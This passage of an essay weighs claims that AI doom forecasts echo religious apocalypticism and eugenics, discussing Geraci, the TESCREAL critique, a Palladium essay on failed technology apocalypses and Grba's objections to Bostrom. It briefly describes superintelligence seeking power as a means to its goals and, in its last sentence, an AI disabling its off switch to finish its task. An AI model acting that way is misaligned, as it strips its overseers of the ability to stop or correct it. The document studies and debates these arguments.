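Some critics trace the advocates' errors to older religious and eugenic ideas. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that Moravec, Kurzweil and similar writers had repeated the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and people receive new bodies. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, repeats the old joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the name TESCREAL. They traced the group to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that its promise of utopia drives the attempt to build AGI.

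The comparison fits some of the texts well. In Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, an immensely powerful being saves the world from destruction and abolishes death. Wennerberg finds the same pattern in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's preferred future, people spend years making superintelligence safe and then hold a party on the night they hand over control. The project gives a future without superintelligence a few short paragraphs. Wennerberg suspects that apocalypse is partly a pleasure to imagine, but he says he is not judging whether the predictions are true.

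Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* looks instead for a pattern of apocalyptic fears in the history of technology. It calls Christian millenarianism only a partial match, because believers expected Christ to turn society into a permanent utopia, whereas people later feared that machines would destroy it. By this test, belief in the Singularity is closer to religion than fear of nuclear war is, since many of the Singularity's advocates also hoped for a utopia. In Victorian Britain, intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. The essay dates the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War, when writers expected ever more powerful weapons to end civilisation. People later feared nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, none of which has ended civilisation.

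This record is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the next prediction safe to ignore. A crude rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next prediction will come true by adding one to the number that already have, then dividing by the total number of past predictions plus two. If none of five predicted catastrophes happened, the rule gives the sixth a one in seven chance. The past predictions also weren't a fair test, because nobody would be left to write the essay if a prediction of extinction had come true, and governments sometimes acted on the warnings, as when they limited their navies by treaty in 1922. According to the essay, each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

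Grba objects that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously possible without explaining how it would arise, and that software built to pursue a set goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. The first objection was stronger in 2014, when there was less evidence of how general AI's abilities might become. The second misses Bostrom's argument, in which the machine seeks power only as a means to whatever goal it already has.

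The religious comparison affects how much weight to give the advocates' word. If some people tend to believe the end is coming whether or not it is, the sincerity of a few hundred of them is weak evidence that it is coming. The comparison doesn't affect arguments that anyone can check, such as Soares and Fallenstein's point that an AI rewarded only for finishing its task has a reason to disable its off switch.
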